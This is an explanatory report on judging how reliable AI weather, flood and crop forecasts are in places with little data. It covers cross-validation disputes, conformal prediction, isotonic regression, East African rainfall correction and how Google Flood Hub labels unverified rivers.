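Some choices in the formula are hard to justify, as Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge. A random forest makes the same predictions whether it receives rainfall in millimetres or the logarithm of rainfall, but the distances change, so the area of applicability changes too. The model may also be right in an unfamiliar place where the index is high, but nobody has evidence that it is.

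An index based on the nearest training point can also be misleading. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimation of local training data point densities* that a place with one similar training point can have the same index as a place with ten. They count the training points within the threshold distance, and in their simulations places with more of them generally had smaller errors. The difference could be large for global flood models, because a whole type of desert catchment may have only one gauge.

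For river forecasts, an index of similarity to the training data would have to include the weather and be recalculated for every forecast, unlike an index for maps of soil or vegetation. A catchment's fixed attributes are not enough, because even a catchment similar to those in the training data can receive a storm larger than any the model was trained on.

### The dispute over cross-validation

The area of applicability only shows where the cross-validation error should apply. That error depends on how the analyst divides the data, and statisticians disagree about how to do it.

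Cross-validation usually assigns points to folds at random. Critics object that nearby places resemble each other, so a withheld point often closely resembles one in the training data. They prefer spatial cross-validation, which withholds whole blocks of territory or removes all training points within some distance of each test point.

The choice of test makes a large difference to the estimated accuracy. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, mapped the number of plant species across South America from clustered survey plots. The same model had an R² of 0.71 with random folds and 0.47 with folds placed further apart. For forest biomass in central Africa, Ploton and others (2020) found R² values between 0.14 and 0.53, depending on the test. Neither gap shows which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody had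 measured a representative sample of the whole mapped area.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that the only sound test is to measure outcomes at randomly chosen locations, with every place on the map having a known chance of selection. The average error at these locations is then an unbiased estimate of the average error across the whole map, however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other. Some test locations will fall close to training points, but only as often as places on the map do.

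By contrast, they argue, spatial cross-validation tests the model only on places far from its training data, so it overestimates the error when much of the map lies close to training points. They demonstrated this with a satellite-based map of forest biomass covering about 930 by 1,640 km of the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth, trained models on 500 of its cells at a time, and compared the estimated errors with the true ones.

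Wadoux and colleagues found that random folds gave nearly the right error when the 500 training cells were spread across the map, while both spatial methods overestimated it for every layout. They also state clearly that random folds underestimated the error when the cells were clustered. River gauges and weather stations are clustered, so the paper's title is a poor guide to what the results imply for global forecasts.

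The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about the remedy. *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, explores ways to handle clustered data. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) proposes choosing folds to match the model's prediction task. The analyst measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then picks folds that put test points at similar distances from the training data. The folds are nearly random when the data are evenly spread and widely separated when the data are clustered.

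Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with more layouts. Matched folds gave reliable estimates when training points were random, unevenly spread or clustered. But when a model was trained in one part of the map and applied to another, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including spatial blocks. The estimates improved when the researchers counted only places inside the area of applicability. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped to develop the matching method. All these comparisons use a single biomass map, so results may differ for other variables.

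Withholding all of South America from a model's training data may be too harsh a test for an unmeasured river in southern Brazil, which has gauges nearby. The opposite problem matters most for countries without data. Even a withheld-continent score may be too generous for a river in Chad, because it still comes from gauged rivers.

An agency could in principle pick 100 river reaches at random from those that Google's system covers and install temporary gauges. The estimated share of reaches where the forecasts did worse than simply predicting the river's average flow would have a standard error of at most five percentage points, however many reaches the system covers. In an average year about 20 of the 100 would reach their five-year flood, but because neighbouring rivers flood together, these would provide less information than 20 unrelated floods. The obstacles are access and money. Some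 of the reaches would be in war zones or days from the nearest road, and leaving those out would mean the sample no longer represented all the reaches covered.

### Why a model's own spread can stay narrow

Many forecasting systems already produce estimates of their uncertainty, as a predicted distribution or as the spread of an ensemble. Training does not ensure that these estimates will grow where the system lacks data.

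A system that predicts a distribution learns the distribution's width from the same records as its central value. Google's river model learns only from gauged rivers, so the width that minimizes its training penalty for a given set of inputs roughly matches its typical error at gauged rivers with similar inputs. The model applies the same rule at an unmeasured river. If its errors there are three times as large and roughly bell-shaped, an interval meant to contain 90% of flows will contain about 42%. The training penalty cannot correct this, because it includes no outcomes from that river.

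Extreme storms pose another problem because a standard LSTM cannot predict flow above a certain ceiling. It computes the width of its uncertainty range from the same outputs, so the width has a ceiling too.

An ensemble might seem safer, since several models would have to be wrong in the same way. But models that learn from the same data often are. The forecast of each member i can be written as:

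forecastᵢ = truth + shared error + own errorᵢ

The spread of an ensemble's forecasts measures only the errors its members do not share, because subtracting one member's forecast from another's cancels both the true value and the shared error. If five neural networks have all learned from humid catchments that heavy rain produces a broad, slow flood, their forecasts for a desert river may agree closely and all be wrong.

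Each tree in a random forest sorts a new case into a group of training cases and predicts that group's average. Beyond the edge of the training data, the trees keep using the outermost groups, however far away the new case is. Meyer and Pebesma show that the resulting prediction interval keeps a constant width outside the training range, while the true value moves away from it. The interval from a simple linear regression, by contrast, widens with distance. In Meyer and Pebesma's European example, the disagreement among 500 trees had a different geographical pattern from the true errors, while the dissimilarity index correlated with those errors at 0.71.

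Separately trained networks have no particular reason to agree about unfamiliar inputs, so a wide spread in their forecasts is a good reason for caution, but a narrow spread may mean only that they share training data. Comparing systems built from different data helps somewhat, as with the three rainfall datasets in Africa, although those datasets also had gauges in common.

A predicted spread can be tested by measuring its coverage, which is how often outcomes fall inside the stated interval, at withheld sites. The published tests of Google's river model don't report this. Nearing and colleagues took their form of distribution from a 2022 paper by Daniel Klotz and others on uncertainty in rainfall–runoff models. They then averaged the medians from three separately trained networks, which discards both the spread each network predicted and the disagreement between networks. Google Research's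 public description of the current model gives no coverage figures either. The most useful figure would be coverage in a withheld-region test, since a distribution can be well calibrated at the gauges used for training and far too narrow elsewhere.

A year of daily river flows gives 365 checks of a 90% prediction interval, but they are not independent, because a model that misjudges one wet season will be wrong for weeks in a row. If the year amounts to about 30 independent checks, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. A short record from a single river can therefore reveal a gross failure but cannot confirm that the intervals contain 90% of flows. Testing many rivers gives a more precise average, but the intervals can still fail on some rivers when the average is close to 90%.

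### Setting intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set an interval around each new forecast. It works with any forecasting model and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

In the simplest version, the analyst trains the model on some of the data and computes the size of its error at n other points, the calibration points. For a 90% interval, the analyst sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration points, that is the 90th smallest error. The interval is the forecast plus or minus the selected error.

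The guarantee relies on the new case coming from the same source as the calibration points. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Without further assumptions, a finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration points. With fewer, the required rank is beyond the end of the list, and the method returns an interval of infinite width.

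The guarantee does not extend to unmeasured rivers, because the calibration rivers are not a random draw from all the rivers the system covers. Longer records don't fix this, since ten thousand daily errors from 99 rivers are still a sample of only 99 rivers.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so the intervals can still fail badly at a few sites. A guarantee for each site would be better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration data almost never contain a case with the same inputs as the new one. Outcomes could behave differently at that point, and no finite sample could rule this out. A method that guarantees coverage there for every possible data distribution must therefore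 give intervals of infinite average width. The result does not apply to input values that recur with positive probability.

A weaker guarantee is possible, but it usually requires very wide intervals. Suppose an aid agency wants at least 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of the sites. Intervals that miss no more than 0.5% of all outcomes would achieve this, because even if every miss fell in one such group, they would miss at most 10% of that group's outcomes. So 99.5% intervals are enough, but they need at least 199 calibration points. Barber and colleagues prove that no assumption-free method can do much better.

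The agency can get narrower intervals by choosing the groups in advance, for example by calibrating separately in each climate zone. Each zone then needs its own calibration points, so this can't be done in a zone with no gauges, where there are no errors to sort.

### Giving more weight to similar places

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to new cases whose inputs have a different distribution from the calibration data. Each calibration point gets a weight equal to the frequency of its inputs among the new cases divided by their frequency in the calibration data. If desert rivers are common among those to be forecast but rare among gauged rivers, data from the few desert gauges get larger weights.

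The new case has a weight too. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, and it receives this share of the total weight:

share at infinity = w(new) / [w(1) + … + w(n) + w(new)]

The analyst sorts the calibration errors and adds up their weights until the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. The error at that point sets the width.

With 99 calibration points of weight 1 and a new site of weight 20, the total weight is 119. The new site's share is 20/119, or 17%, which leaves 83% for the known errors. Their running total never reaches 90%, so a 90% interval is unbounded. An 80% interval is still possible, but it uses the 96th smallest error, compared with the 80th for a new site of weight 1.

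| Weight of the new site | Share at infinity | Error that sets an 80% interval | Error that sets a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80th smallest | 90th smallest |
| 5 | 5% | 84th smallest | 94th smallest |
| 11 | 10% | 88th smallest | 99th smallest (the largest) |
| 20 | 17% | 96th smallest | none: unbounded |
| 25 | 20.2% | none: unbounded | none: unbounded |

An infinite 90% interval for this river's flow means that the calibration record has too few similar places to support a 90% statement, although it can support an 80% one. The flow must have some limit, but the infinite interval still gives a forecaster more accurate information than a narrow interval borrowed from other places would. The forecaster can publish the 80% interval, use physical knowledge to limit the range, or decline to give a probability.

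By this calculation, new gauges would help most on rivers similar to the new site. If the weights stay fixed, five more calibration rivers of weight 20 would bring the new site's share down to 10% or less and make the 90% interval finite. It would take 81 more rivers of weight 1 to do the same.

The true weights are unknown, but an analyst can estimate them without outcome data by training a classifier to distinguish the inputs of calibration places from those of the places to be forecast. If the classifier gives a probability p that a place belongs to the second group, the weight for that place is p / (1 − p). Global datasets contain the attributes of unmeasured rivers, so this method is practical even in countries that share no streamflow data.

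Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes when the test cases resembled the calibration data, but only 82.2% when the researchers shifted the mix of test cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. These data have only five inputs, and estimating weights from dozens of catchment attributes would be much harder.

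Weighting also makes the result less stable, because a few points carry most of the weight. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted points that would be as informative is:

effective number = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 90 of 99 calibration rivers have weight 1 and the other nine have weight 20, the effective number is about 20.

In a large dataset, a site unlike any in the record may not produce an infinite interval as a warning. With 1,000 calibration points of weight 1, a new site of weight 20 has only 2% of the total weight, so its 90% interval is finite, and the width comes entirely from dissimilar rivers. The guarantee remains formally correct because it is an average over all the places to be forecast. A dissimilarity index would flag the site whether the interval was finite or infinite, so it is worth computing alongside the interval.

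Estimated weights can also hide a complete lack of similar places in the calibration data. In about 2% of cases, one of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used gave a probability of 1 that a point belonged to the new group, which implies an infinite weight. They capped its probabilities at 0.99 to avoid numerical trouble, which limits the weight to 99. If the method were applied to rivers, a forecaster would most want to know about the sites where this happens, and the theory does not cover places whose inputs could never occur in the calibration data.

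Most importantly, the weighted guarantee assumes that the same inputs lead to the same distribution of outcomes everywhere. Weights can correct for a region that has more deserts than the calibration data, but not for a different relation between inputs and outcomes there. If the high-yielding Rwandan fields in the withheld-country maize test had matched the others in every input, every weight would have been 1, and the intervals would have been finite, narrow and too low.

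## Correcting a global model with local observations

A few years of local measurements may be enough to correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too confident, but they can't add information that the forecasts never contained.

### Turning a single forecast into probabilities

A weather service that keeps its past forecasts alongside its own measurements can work out what usually happens after each forecast value. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019) describes a way to do this that requires almost no choices from the user. Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) assumes only that the chance of rain exceeding any given amount is never lower when the forecast is higher.

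The table shows an invented record of six days, sorted by forecast, with the probabilities that IDR gives.

| Forecast (mm) | Rain measured (mm) | Chance of more than 3 mm | Chance of more than 5 mm | Chance of more than 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 12 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

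To get the column for 5 mm, the analyst marks each day 1 if more than 5 mm fell and 0 if not, which gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second day breaks the rule because its 3 mm forecast has a higher value than the next day's 5 mm forecast. The analyst replaces both values with their average, ½. That is still higher than the following day's 0, so the analyst averages all three days' values to get ⅓. The sequence now never falls, so the column is finished.

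Repeating this for every amount in the record gives a full distribution for each forecast. After a forecast of 5 mm, there is a 50% chance of 2 mm, a 17% chance of 4 mm and a 33% chance of 6 mm. A new forecast of 6.5 mm is halfway between 5 mm and 8 mm, so its chance of more than 3 mm is 75%, halfway between the 50% for 5 mm and the 100% for 8 mm. Of all the distributions that satisfy the ordering rule, the fitted ones have the lowest CRPS on the past data.

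IDR uses only the order of the past forecasts. If a model doubled every rainfall amount, the fitted distributions would stay the same, so IDR can repair calibration by removing a consistent bias of any size. It cannot create discrimination, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. If the forecasts ranked those days no better than chance, the averaging would merge most of the record, and nearly every forecast would get the same distribution, which is climatology.

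In *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) fitted IDR to eight years of rainfall at Frankfurt airport and tested it on the next two. One day ahead, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast had a CRPS of 1.13 mm, and IDR reduced this to 0.73. Part of the gain comes from giving a distribution instead of one value. The uncorrected ECMWF ensemble scored 0.75, although an ensemble typically needs 10 to 15 times as much computing power as a single forecast. IDR had an advantage over the ensemble because its fit to past observations accounted for how rain at the airport differs from the average over a grid cell. A conformal method scored 0.85 because it used nearly the same spread of errors on wet and dry days.

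The probabilities that IDR produces are coarser than they look. In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) applied IDR to an AI model's wind forecasts and recorded the probability each resulting forecast gave to values at or below the one observed. In a calibrated system, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the study, they clustered at simple fractions such as ½ and ⅓ because each is an average over a group of past days. The group of three days in the table, for example, can only produce thirds. The usual charts have too few bars to show the clusters. Smoothing removed the clusters and left the CRPS almost unchanged, but it introduced other calibration errors.

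### Rainfall forecasts in East Africa

The weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia produce their own regional rainfall forecasts but lack the computing power to run them as ensembles up to two weeks ahead. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects ECMWF's global ensemble instead.

The system is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which uses two neural networks during training. The first takes the mean and spread of ECMWF's forecasts of rain, cloud, moisture, wind and other variables, along with elevation and random numbers, and produces a map of rainfall. The second learns to distinguish these maps from satellite maps of real rain, and its feedback makes the first network's maps more realistic. After training, each new set of random numbers produces another plausible map for the same day.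 A standard desktop computer without a graphics processor can produce 1,000 maps for each of seven lead times in under 30 minutes. Training each model takes one to three days on one graphics processor.

Averaged over the region, ECMWF's uncorrected forecasts became worse than climatology after two to three days for 24-hour rain and in less than a day for six-hour rain. With the cGAN correction, both stayed better than climatology through seven days. IDR gave about the same improvement, whether Cooper and colleagues applied it to ECMWF's forecasts or to those of GraphCast and FuXi. Since such different models scored similarly after correction, much of the difference between their uncorrected forecasts was probably miscalibration.

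The team trained its models on data from 2018–2021 and tested them on a year of data starting in June 2023. They chose some versions of the cGAN after seeing results for that year, which could have made those versions look better than they were. But they had trained every model before data from a second test year, starting in September 2024, became available, and the models ranked largely the same in that year. The correction also continued to work after two upgrades of ECMWF's model, including one that doubled the ensemble's resolution.

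The regional average hides places where correction did not help:

- Over the Congo rainforest, the corrected ECMWF forecasts improved but were still not reliably better than climatology.
- In northern Somalia, South Sudan and the deserts to the north, there was little or no gain over climatology.
- In western Ethiopia, the result differed between the two test years.

GraphCast with IDR had a slightly better regional average than the cGAN, mainly because it did better over the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan. The cGAN did better in the more populated parts of Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda. A service that chose between them by the regional average would pick GraphCast with IDR, which is worse for most of its users.

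A more basic limit is that the system is trained on IMERG, a satellite-based estimate, rather than directly on rain gauges. IMERG also provides the climatology and the test data. Cooper and colleagues note that IMERG is less reliable for drizzle and heavy rain, and they suspect errors over swamps and in South Sudan. As with AI models tested against ERA5, the scores do not account for errors in the reference data. Measuring how much of the gain applies to rain on the ground would require a comparison with independent gauges.

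Cooper and colleagues report that forecasters in the region have run the system routinely for three years. However, *Can Artificial Intelligence Transform Climate Forecasting and Early Warning in Eastern Africa?* (Machio, 2026), written for the regional climate centre ICPAC, reports that national services are still testing and validating it before full operational adoption. The services use it as one more source of guidance alongside conventional forecasts.

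### Retraining a flood model on one river

A river agency can adjust the model itself, as well as correct its output, by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of data. *Fine Flood Forecasts* tests this with an LSTM that predicts the next day's flow. The researchers first trained the model on 6,375 basins from the open Caravan collection, then made a separate copy for each of 159 randomly chosen basins and trained it further on that basin's record.

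| Model | Mean NSE | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one basin only | 0.358 | 0.541 |
| Trained on all basins | 0.473 | 0.583 |
| Trained on all basins, then fine-tuned | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Local data alone gave the worst model, and adding local data to a global model gave the best. The mean score rose more than the median because the largest gains came in basins where the global model had done badly. However, the global model's score explained only 11% of the variation in gains, and some of that link would arise by chance, since a basin whose first score was low by chance tends to score higher on any second attempt.

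Fine-tuning made the forecasts worse in 22% of the 1,272 cases, each of which paired one basin with one of eight versions of the global model. An agency therefore has to hold back part of its record to test whether the fine-tuned model is better, and a short record may not be enough for both fine-tuning and testing.

All 159 basins were in the global training set, so the test measures the benefit of specialising on records the model had already been trained on. An agency with unpublished records might gain more. The scores also measure accuracy for flow in general, not for flood peaks. A river without a gauge cannot benefit in this way because it has no record to train on. Fine-tuning on a neighbouring river might help, but this experiment did not test that.

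### Combining crop cuts with photographs

Crop insurers in Africa often base payouts on a zone's average yield, which they estimate from crop cuts in some of its fields. Photographs are cheaper, but yields predicted from them can be biased. *Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* (Li, Irgau et al., 2025) combines crop cuts with photo-based predictions through prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of accurate measurements to correct a larger set of predictions.

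They trained neural networks to predict yield from a photograph and adjusted the results for each field's location. The estimate for a zone is then:

average yield = mean of crop cuts − λ · (mean prediction in cut fields − mean prediction in photo-only fields)

Suppose 20 fields with crop cuts average 2.0 tonnes per hectare. The network predicts an average of 2.6 tonnes for these fields and 2.4 for 80 others that have only photographs. It overestimates by 0.6 tonnes, but this bias affects both predictions and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of 0.2 tonnes suggests that the 20 fields yielded slightly more than the rest. With λ at 0.5, half of this difference is subtracted from the crop-cut average, giving an estimate of 1.9 tonnes. The data determine λ, which moves towards zero if the photographs contain little information about yield, so in large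 samples the estimate is never less precise than the crop cuts alone.

The data came from nearly 20,000 fields of rice in Nigeria and maize in Zambia and Zimbabwe. Adding photographs improved the estimates as much as taking 73% more crop cuts for rice and 12–23% more for maize. In a zone with 20 crop cuts, that is equivalent to having about 35 for rice and 22 to 25 for maize. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true average in 92–95% of cases, and the gains held in zones with as few as 20 fields.

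The maize figures are more believable than the rice figure. In theory, the precision of the estimate depends on how much of the variation within a zone the photographs explain (R²), the number of crop cuts n and the number of photo-only fields N:

gain in effective sample size = 1 / (1 − R² · N / (n + N)) − 1

With four photo-only fields for each crop cut and the average R² in each dataset, this gives a gain of 13–26% for maize, close to the measured gains. For rice it gives about 19%, far below the measured 73%. The rice data cover only 29 zones, and Li and colleagues report that their own theoretical estimate is within the margin of error. A new rice survey would therefore probably show a smaller gain.

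They also had no photo-only fields, so they simulated some by drawing repeatedly from the fields they had, which guarantees that both groups are alike. In practice, an insurer has to choose the fields for crop cuts at random, because the groups may differ if surveyors skip fields where the crop has failed. Random selection also makes the method safe in a new country, because the local crop cuts correct the network even if photographs relate to yield differently there. However, the method produces an estimate at harvest, which is too late for an early warning.

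### How many years or fields are enough

Correcting an average takes little data. In the maize test that withheld whole countries, a forecast for Rwanda based on the other countries' average yield was 1,488 kg per hectare too low. Yields on Rwandan fields had a standard deviation of 1,874 kg per hectare, so the average of 30 randomly chosen fields would have a standard error of 1,874/√30, or about 342 kg. Using that average as the forecast for every field would raise R² from −0.63 to about −0.03. Sampling more fields would bring R² closer to zero but never above it, because high-yielding and low-yielding fields would still get the same forecast. Thirty fields from one village would give a much less reliable estimate of the national average than thirty spread across the country.

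Correcting a full forecast distribution takes more data than a simpler correction. At four European airports, Henzi and colleagues used between 1,500 and 3,000 days of forecasts and measurements (roughly four to eight years) for isotonic distributional regression (IDR). Two older methods that assume a particular shape for the distribution did about as well as they could with 720 days. Longer records are not always better, because forecast models change and stations replace instruments, so old errors may not resemble new ones. One remedy is to run the current model on past dates. ECMWF keeps 20 years of these hindcasts, which a weather service could pair with its own gauge records.

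Dry places need even longer records. When Cooper and colleagues fitted IDR separately to each 11 km grid box, the results were poor because four years of data contained too few independent rain events. They instead sorted the boxes into 12 categories, mostly by elevation and dryness, and fitted one correction to 10,000 randomly chosen data points from each category. Pooling makes up for short records, but it assumes that forecasts go wrong in the same way throughout a category, so a swamp gets the same correction as dry land at the same elevation.

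Rare extremes are the hardest to correct. In the six-day example, a forecast of 40 mm is higher than any in the record, so IDR gives it the same distribution as a forecast of 20 mm, with a 50% chance of 9 mm and a 50% chance of 15 mm. Anything above 15 mm, the wettest day so far, gets zero probability. If the climate is stable, the chance that next year brings a wetter day than any in the past n years is 1/(n + 1). With four years of data, that is a one in five chance of a day to which IDR gave zero probability. Methods that assume a shape for the distribution can give probabilities for wetter days, but those probabilities depend on a shape that the local data cannot confirm.

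The cGAN also has trouble with extremes, producing days with more than about 80 mm of rain too rarely, and even less often than ECMWF's uncorrected forecasts. Cooper and colleagues corrected the frequency with quantile mapping, which replaces each forecast amount with the observed amount of the same rank. If 4 mm an hour is as rare in the forecasts as 6 mm an hour is in the observations, a forecast of 4 becomes 6. But this made the CRPS worse, presumably because it adds heavy rain without identifying which days should get it. *Predicting East Africa's rainfall extremes with calibrated, hybrid physical and AI systems* (2026) instead calibrates the probability of exceeding chosen thresholds. Its case studies show encouraging gains for heavy rain, measured against both satellite and gauge data.

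### Who pays for the observations and who keeps them

Google.org funds the East African rainfall project through the UN World Food Programme, and the Danish government funds a related one, according to Machio. ICPAC runs both with the national services. As part of this work, Uganda has digitised paper weather records that go back to the 1940s. Most of these records predate ECMWF's hindcasts, so they cannot be used to train a correction to the hindcasts, but they can improve the local climatology and show how often extremes occur.

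Owners of data also have reasons not to share it. The crop cuts belong to Pula, an insurance company, which released the Nigerian and Zimbabwean data but kept the Zambian data, about three quarters of the fields, as commercially sensitive. Fine-tuning suits agencies in the same position, since they can download the global flood model and train it on their own computers without sharing their records. The agency gets a better forecast, but the global model does not improve for neighboring countries, and outsiders cannot check the result.

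A correction also requires someone to keep collecting the data. The final version of NASA's IMERG version 7, the dataset used to train the East African system, ended in October 2025. ECMWF's AI model AIFS had become operational in February 2025. The overlap of about eight months was too short for Cooper and colleagues to train a correction for AIFS.

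## How a forecast can show that it is less reliable here

A forecast for an unmeasured river cannot be corrected against a local record. If it is published with the same colours and percentages as a forecast for a measured river, most users will assume that the two are equally reliable.

### Doubt about the event and doubt about the model

A 30% chance of flooding expresses uncertainty about whether a river will flood, but not about whether the model's probabilities are reliable for that particular river. The spread of an ensemble also mostly expresses the first kind of uncertainty.

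A forecaster can sometimes fold both doubts into one number. Let w be the chance that the model works at this river, and suppose that where it doesn't work, its forecast carries no information beyond climatology:

published probability = w · model's probability + (1 − w) · climatology

If the model gives a 60% chance of flooding, floods normally occur in 10% of such weeks, and the model's forecast has a weight (w) of 0.4, the published figure is 30%. That is high enough for an aid agency that acts at 20%, but not for one that waits for 50%. If only the 60% were published with a caution, each agency would have to guess w.

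A single probability does not show how much is known about the model's local reliability. Suppose a second village also has a 30% forecast, but from a model with a long and good local record. The two forecasts are equivalent for an immediate decision. But in the first village, finding out whether the model works there would move an official's estimate to 60% or 10%, so it may be worth phoning someone upstream who knows how the river behaved after earlier forecasts. In the second village, the model's reliability is already known. Doubt about the model is therefore worth showing separately when someone can reduce it.

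### Six options and their costs

| Option | What the user gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the forecast | Nothing | Useful warnings are lost, and a blank map can look like safety |
| Restrict it to experts | Nothing, unless an expert passes it on | It depends on a local specialist with time to interpret it |
| Attach a confidence label | The forecast and a caution | The user must guess how far to discount it |
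| Widen the stated range | A less precise forecast | The range may be too wide to settle a decision |
| Fall back to climatology | The usual frequency for the season | There is no warning of an unusual week |
| Publish the local record | The forecast with its past hits and misses | The record takes years to build and needs someone to observe floods |

Widening the range causes more difficulty for some users than for others. Suppose a bridge floods when the river's flow reaches 800 cubic metres per second. If the forecast range is 300 to 500, the engineer can leave the bridge open. If the forecaster widens the range to 100 to 900 to reflect the uncertainty more accurately, the engineer cannot decide whether to close the bridge unless the forecaster also gives the chance that the flow will exceed 800.

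A forecast system's local record is the easiest evidence for a resident to understand, but it is weak evidence of how well the system predicts rare floods. Ten years contain about two five-year floods. A system that catches only half of such floods has a 25% chance of catching both, so a perfect record would prove little. Adding results from other rivers gives a larger sample but assumes that those rivers are similar.

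### How Google marks unverified rivers

Google withholds some forecasts from Flood Hub's default map, which shows only the sites where it considers its model verified. Users can switch on the other sites, which Google labels "virtual gauges" and intends for hydrologists and other experts. Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub*, a guide for open-source investigators, illustrates this with the Cuanza River in Angola. When Matias (2024) announced the virtual gauges in *How we're helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*, there were close to 250,000 of them in more than 150 countries.

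Google Research's *Flood Hub* shows a notice when a user switches on additional gauges. One version warns of "varying levels of confidence" and adds that some gauges may be more accurate than others. Another refers to locations where the model "wasn't verified". The first wording suggests a scale, but the notice applies to the whole view and gives no rating for any one river.

Google gives software developers a yes-or-no field called qualityVerified. Its *REST Resource* page advises developers to "use with caution" when the field is false, but doesn't specify what caution would involve. The field is also true for any gauge that has no model, so a developer who wants verified forecasts must check a second field, hasModel. Searches for current flood status leave out unverified sites unless the developer asks for them, according to Google's *Method* page for that service.

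*An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* (Cohen, 2024) explains that the "unverified" label covers both sites where Google lacked the data to test the model and sites where the model was tested and did not do well enough. Users should treat the two differently, because results from similar rivers are still a reasonable guide at an untested river but not at one where the model failed its test. Splitting the label into "untested" and "tested, poor" would take Google almost no work, since it must already know which sites belong in each group.

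### What "verified" means

Matias says the public map shows only points where historical data from reliable streamflow sensors can confirm the model's accuracy. Cohen, writing the same day, describes two other ways a site can qualify.

The first uses radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites. One algorithm sorts the pixels of each image into wet and dry, and another detects whether the image shows a flood. Google then counts the site as verified if floods in the images coincide with days when the modelled flow exceeds its ten-year level.

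This test probably uses very few floods. Over ten years of images, a river exceeds its ten-year level about once, and a satellite that passes every 12 days would detect a three-day flood only about one time in four. Many verified sites may therefore have passed because of a single flood. A match in timing also gives little evidence about how much water will come or how often the model raises false alarms.

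A site can also qualify because a nearby and hydrologically similar site has passed either test. This extrapolation added 30% more locations. The inference is sensible, but the yes-or-no field does not show whether "verified" is based on decades of gauge readings, one satellite image or a neighbouring river. Publishing the type of evidence and the number of floods behind each verification would be more informative than a finer scale of confidence.

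### From the map to the phone

Most people at risk will never open Flood Hub. Google also sends alerts through Search, Maps and Android notifications, according to Google Research's *Flood Forecasting*. The help page *How Flood Forecasts models work* says that a second model, which predicts where water will spread, determines whom to notify, but the page doesn't mention a confidence rating. If the alerts follow the map's default, only people beside verified rivers will get them, and the alerts won't show how strong the verification was.

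Flood Hub uses the same general disclaimer everywhere. When the service reached New Zealand, the NZ Herald quoted a statement that predictions "are still a work in progress" and that nobody should rely on them alone in an emergency. Because the warning is the same for the Rhine and an unmeasured river in Chad, it doesn't help users tell which forecast is less reliable. Google initially held back phone alerts in New Zealand and planned to give the data to government before individuals. Putting a local authority between the model and the public in this way may be the most useful form of restriction where the authority has enough staff.

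Flood Hub plots only the median flow, which leaves out most of the uncertainty information that the river model computes. Plotting the predicted range as well would show the model's uncertainty about the flow, although that range has not been tested at ungauged rivers.

Google's flash-flood model computes a probability, but Google's *Method* page for flash floods lists only a "likely" area and a "highly likely" one, with no percentage and no field for verification. One mayor may read "likely" as 40% and another as 80%. Nobody outside Google can test the calibration either, because the labels don't specify how often a flood should occur. Google responds to poor data mainly by withholding forecasts, limiting coverage to densely populated areas because of gaps in its flood dataset.

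### How GloFAS shows probability

GloFAS, the physical system that Google's model competed against, displays much more about the uncertainty of an event. ECMWF describes a map of river points coloured by the highest flow forecast over the next 30 days:

- Purple means that the average of the ensemble exceeds the 20-year flood level.
- Red means that it lies between the five-year and 20-year levels.
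- Yellow means that it lies between the two-year and five-year levels, or that the chance of exceeding the two-year level is above 20%.

A river with a 25% chance of a minor flood can have the same colour as one where a one-in-four-year flood is the central forecast. Clicking on a point shows the probabilities and the expected timing of the peak, so a trained user can tell the two cases apart.

The pop-up also shows how the last eight forecasts compared. If all eight predicted a flood on the same day, a forecaster may reasonably be more confident about the weather. But a river model that always overestimates will be wrong in all eight, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model suits the river. The percentages have the same problem because they come from running different weather forecasts through one river model. ECMWF's description of the display mentions no rating of how reliable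 the system is at each point.

### What the experiments tested

Research on communication has mostly dealt with uncertainty about events and numbers. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people can interpret probabilities, but that understanding varies with wording and context. It cites a 2022 review of weather communication by Ripberger and others, and older studies of farmers in Zimbabwe and herders in Ethiopia and Kenya. A message therefore has to be tested on the people who will receive it.

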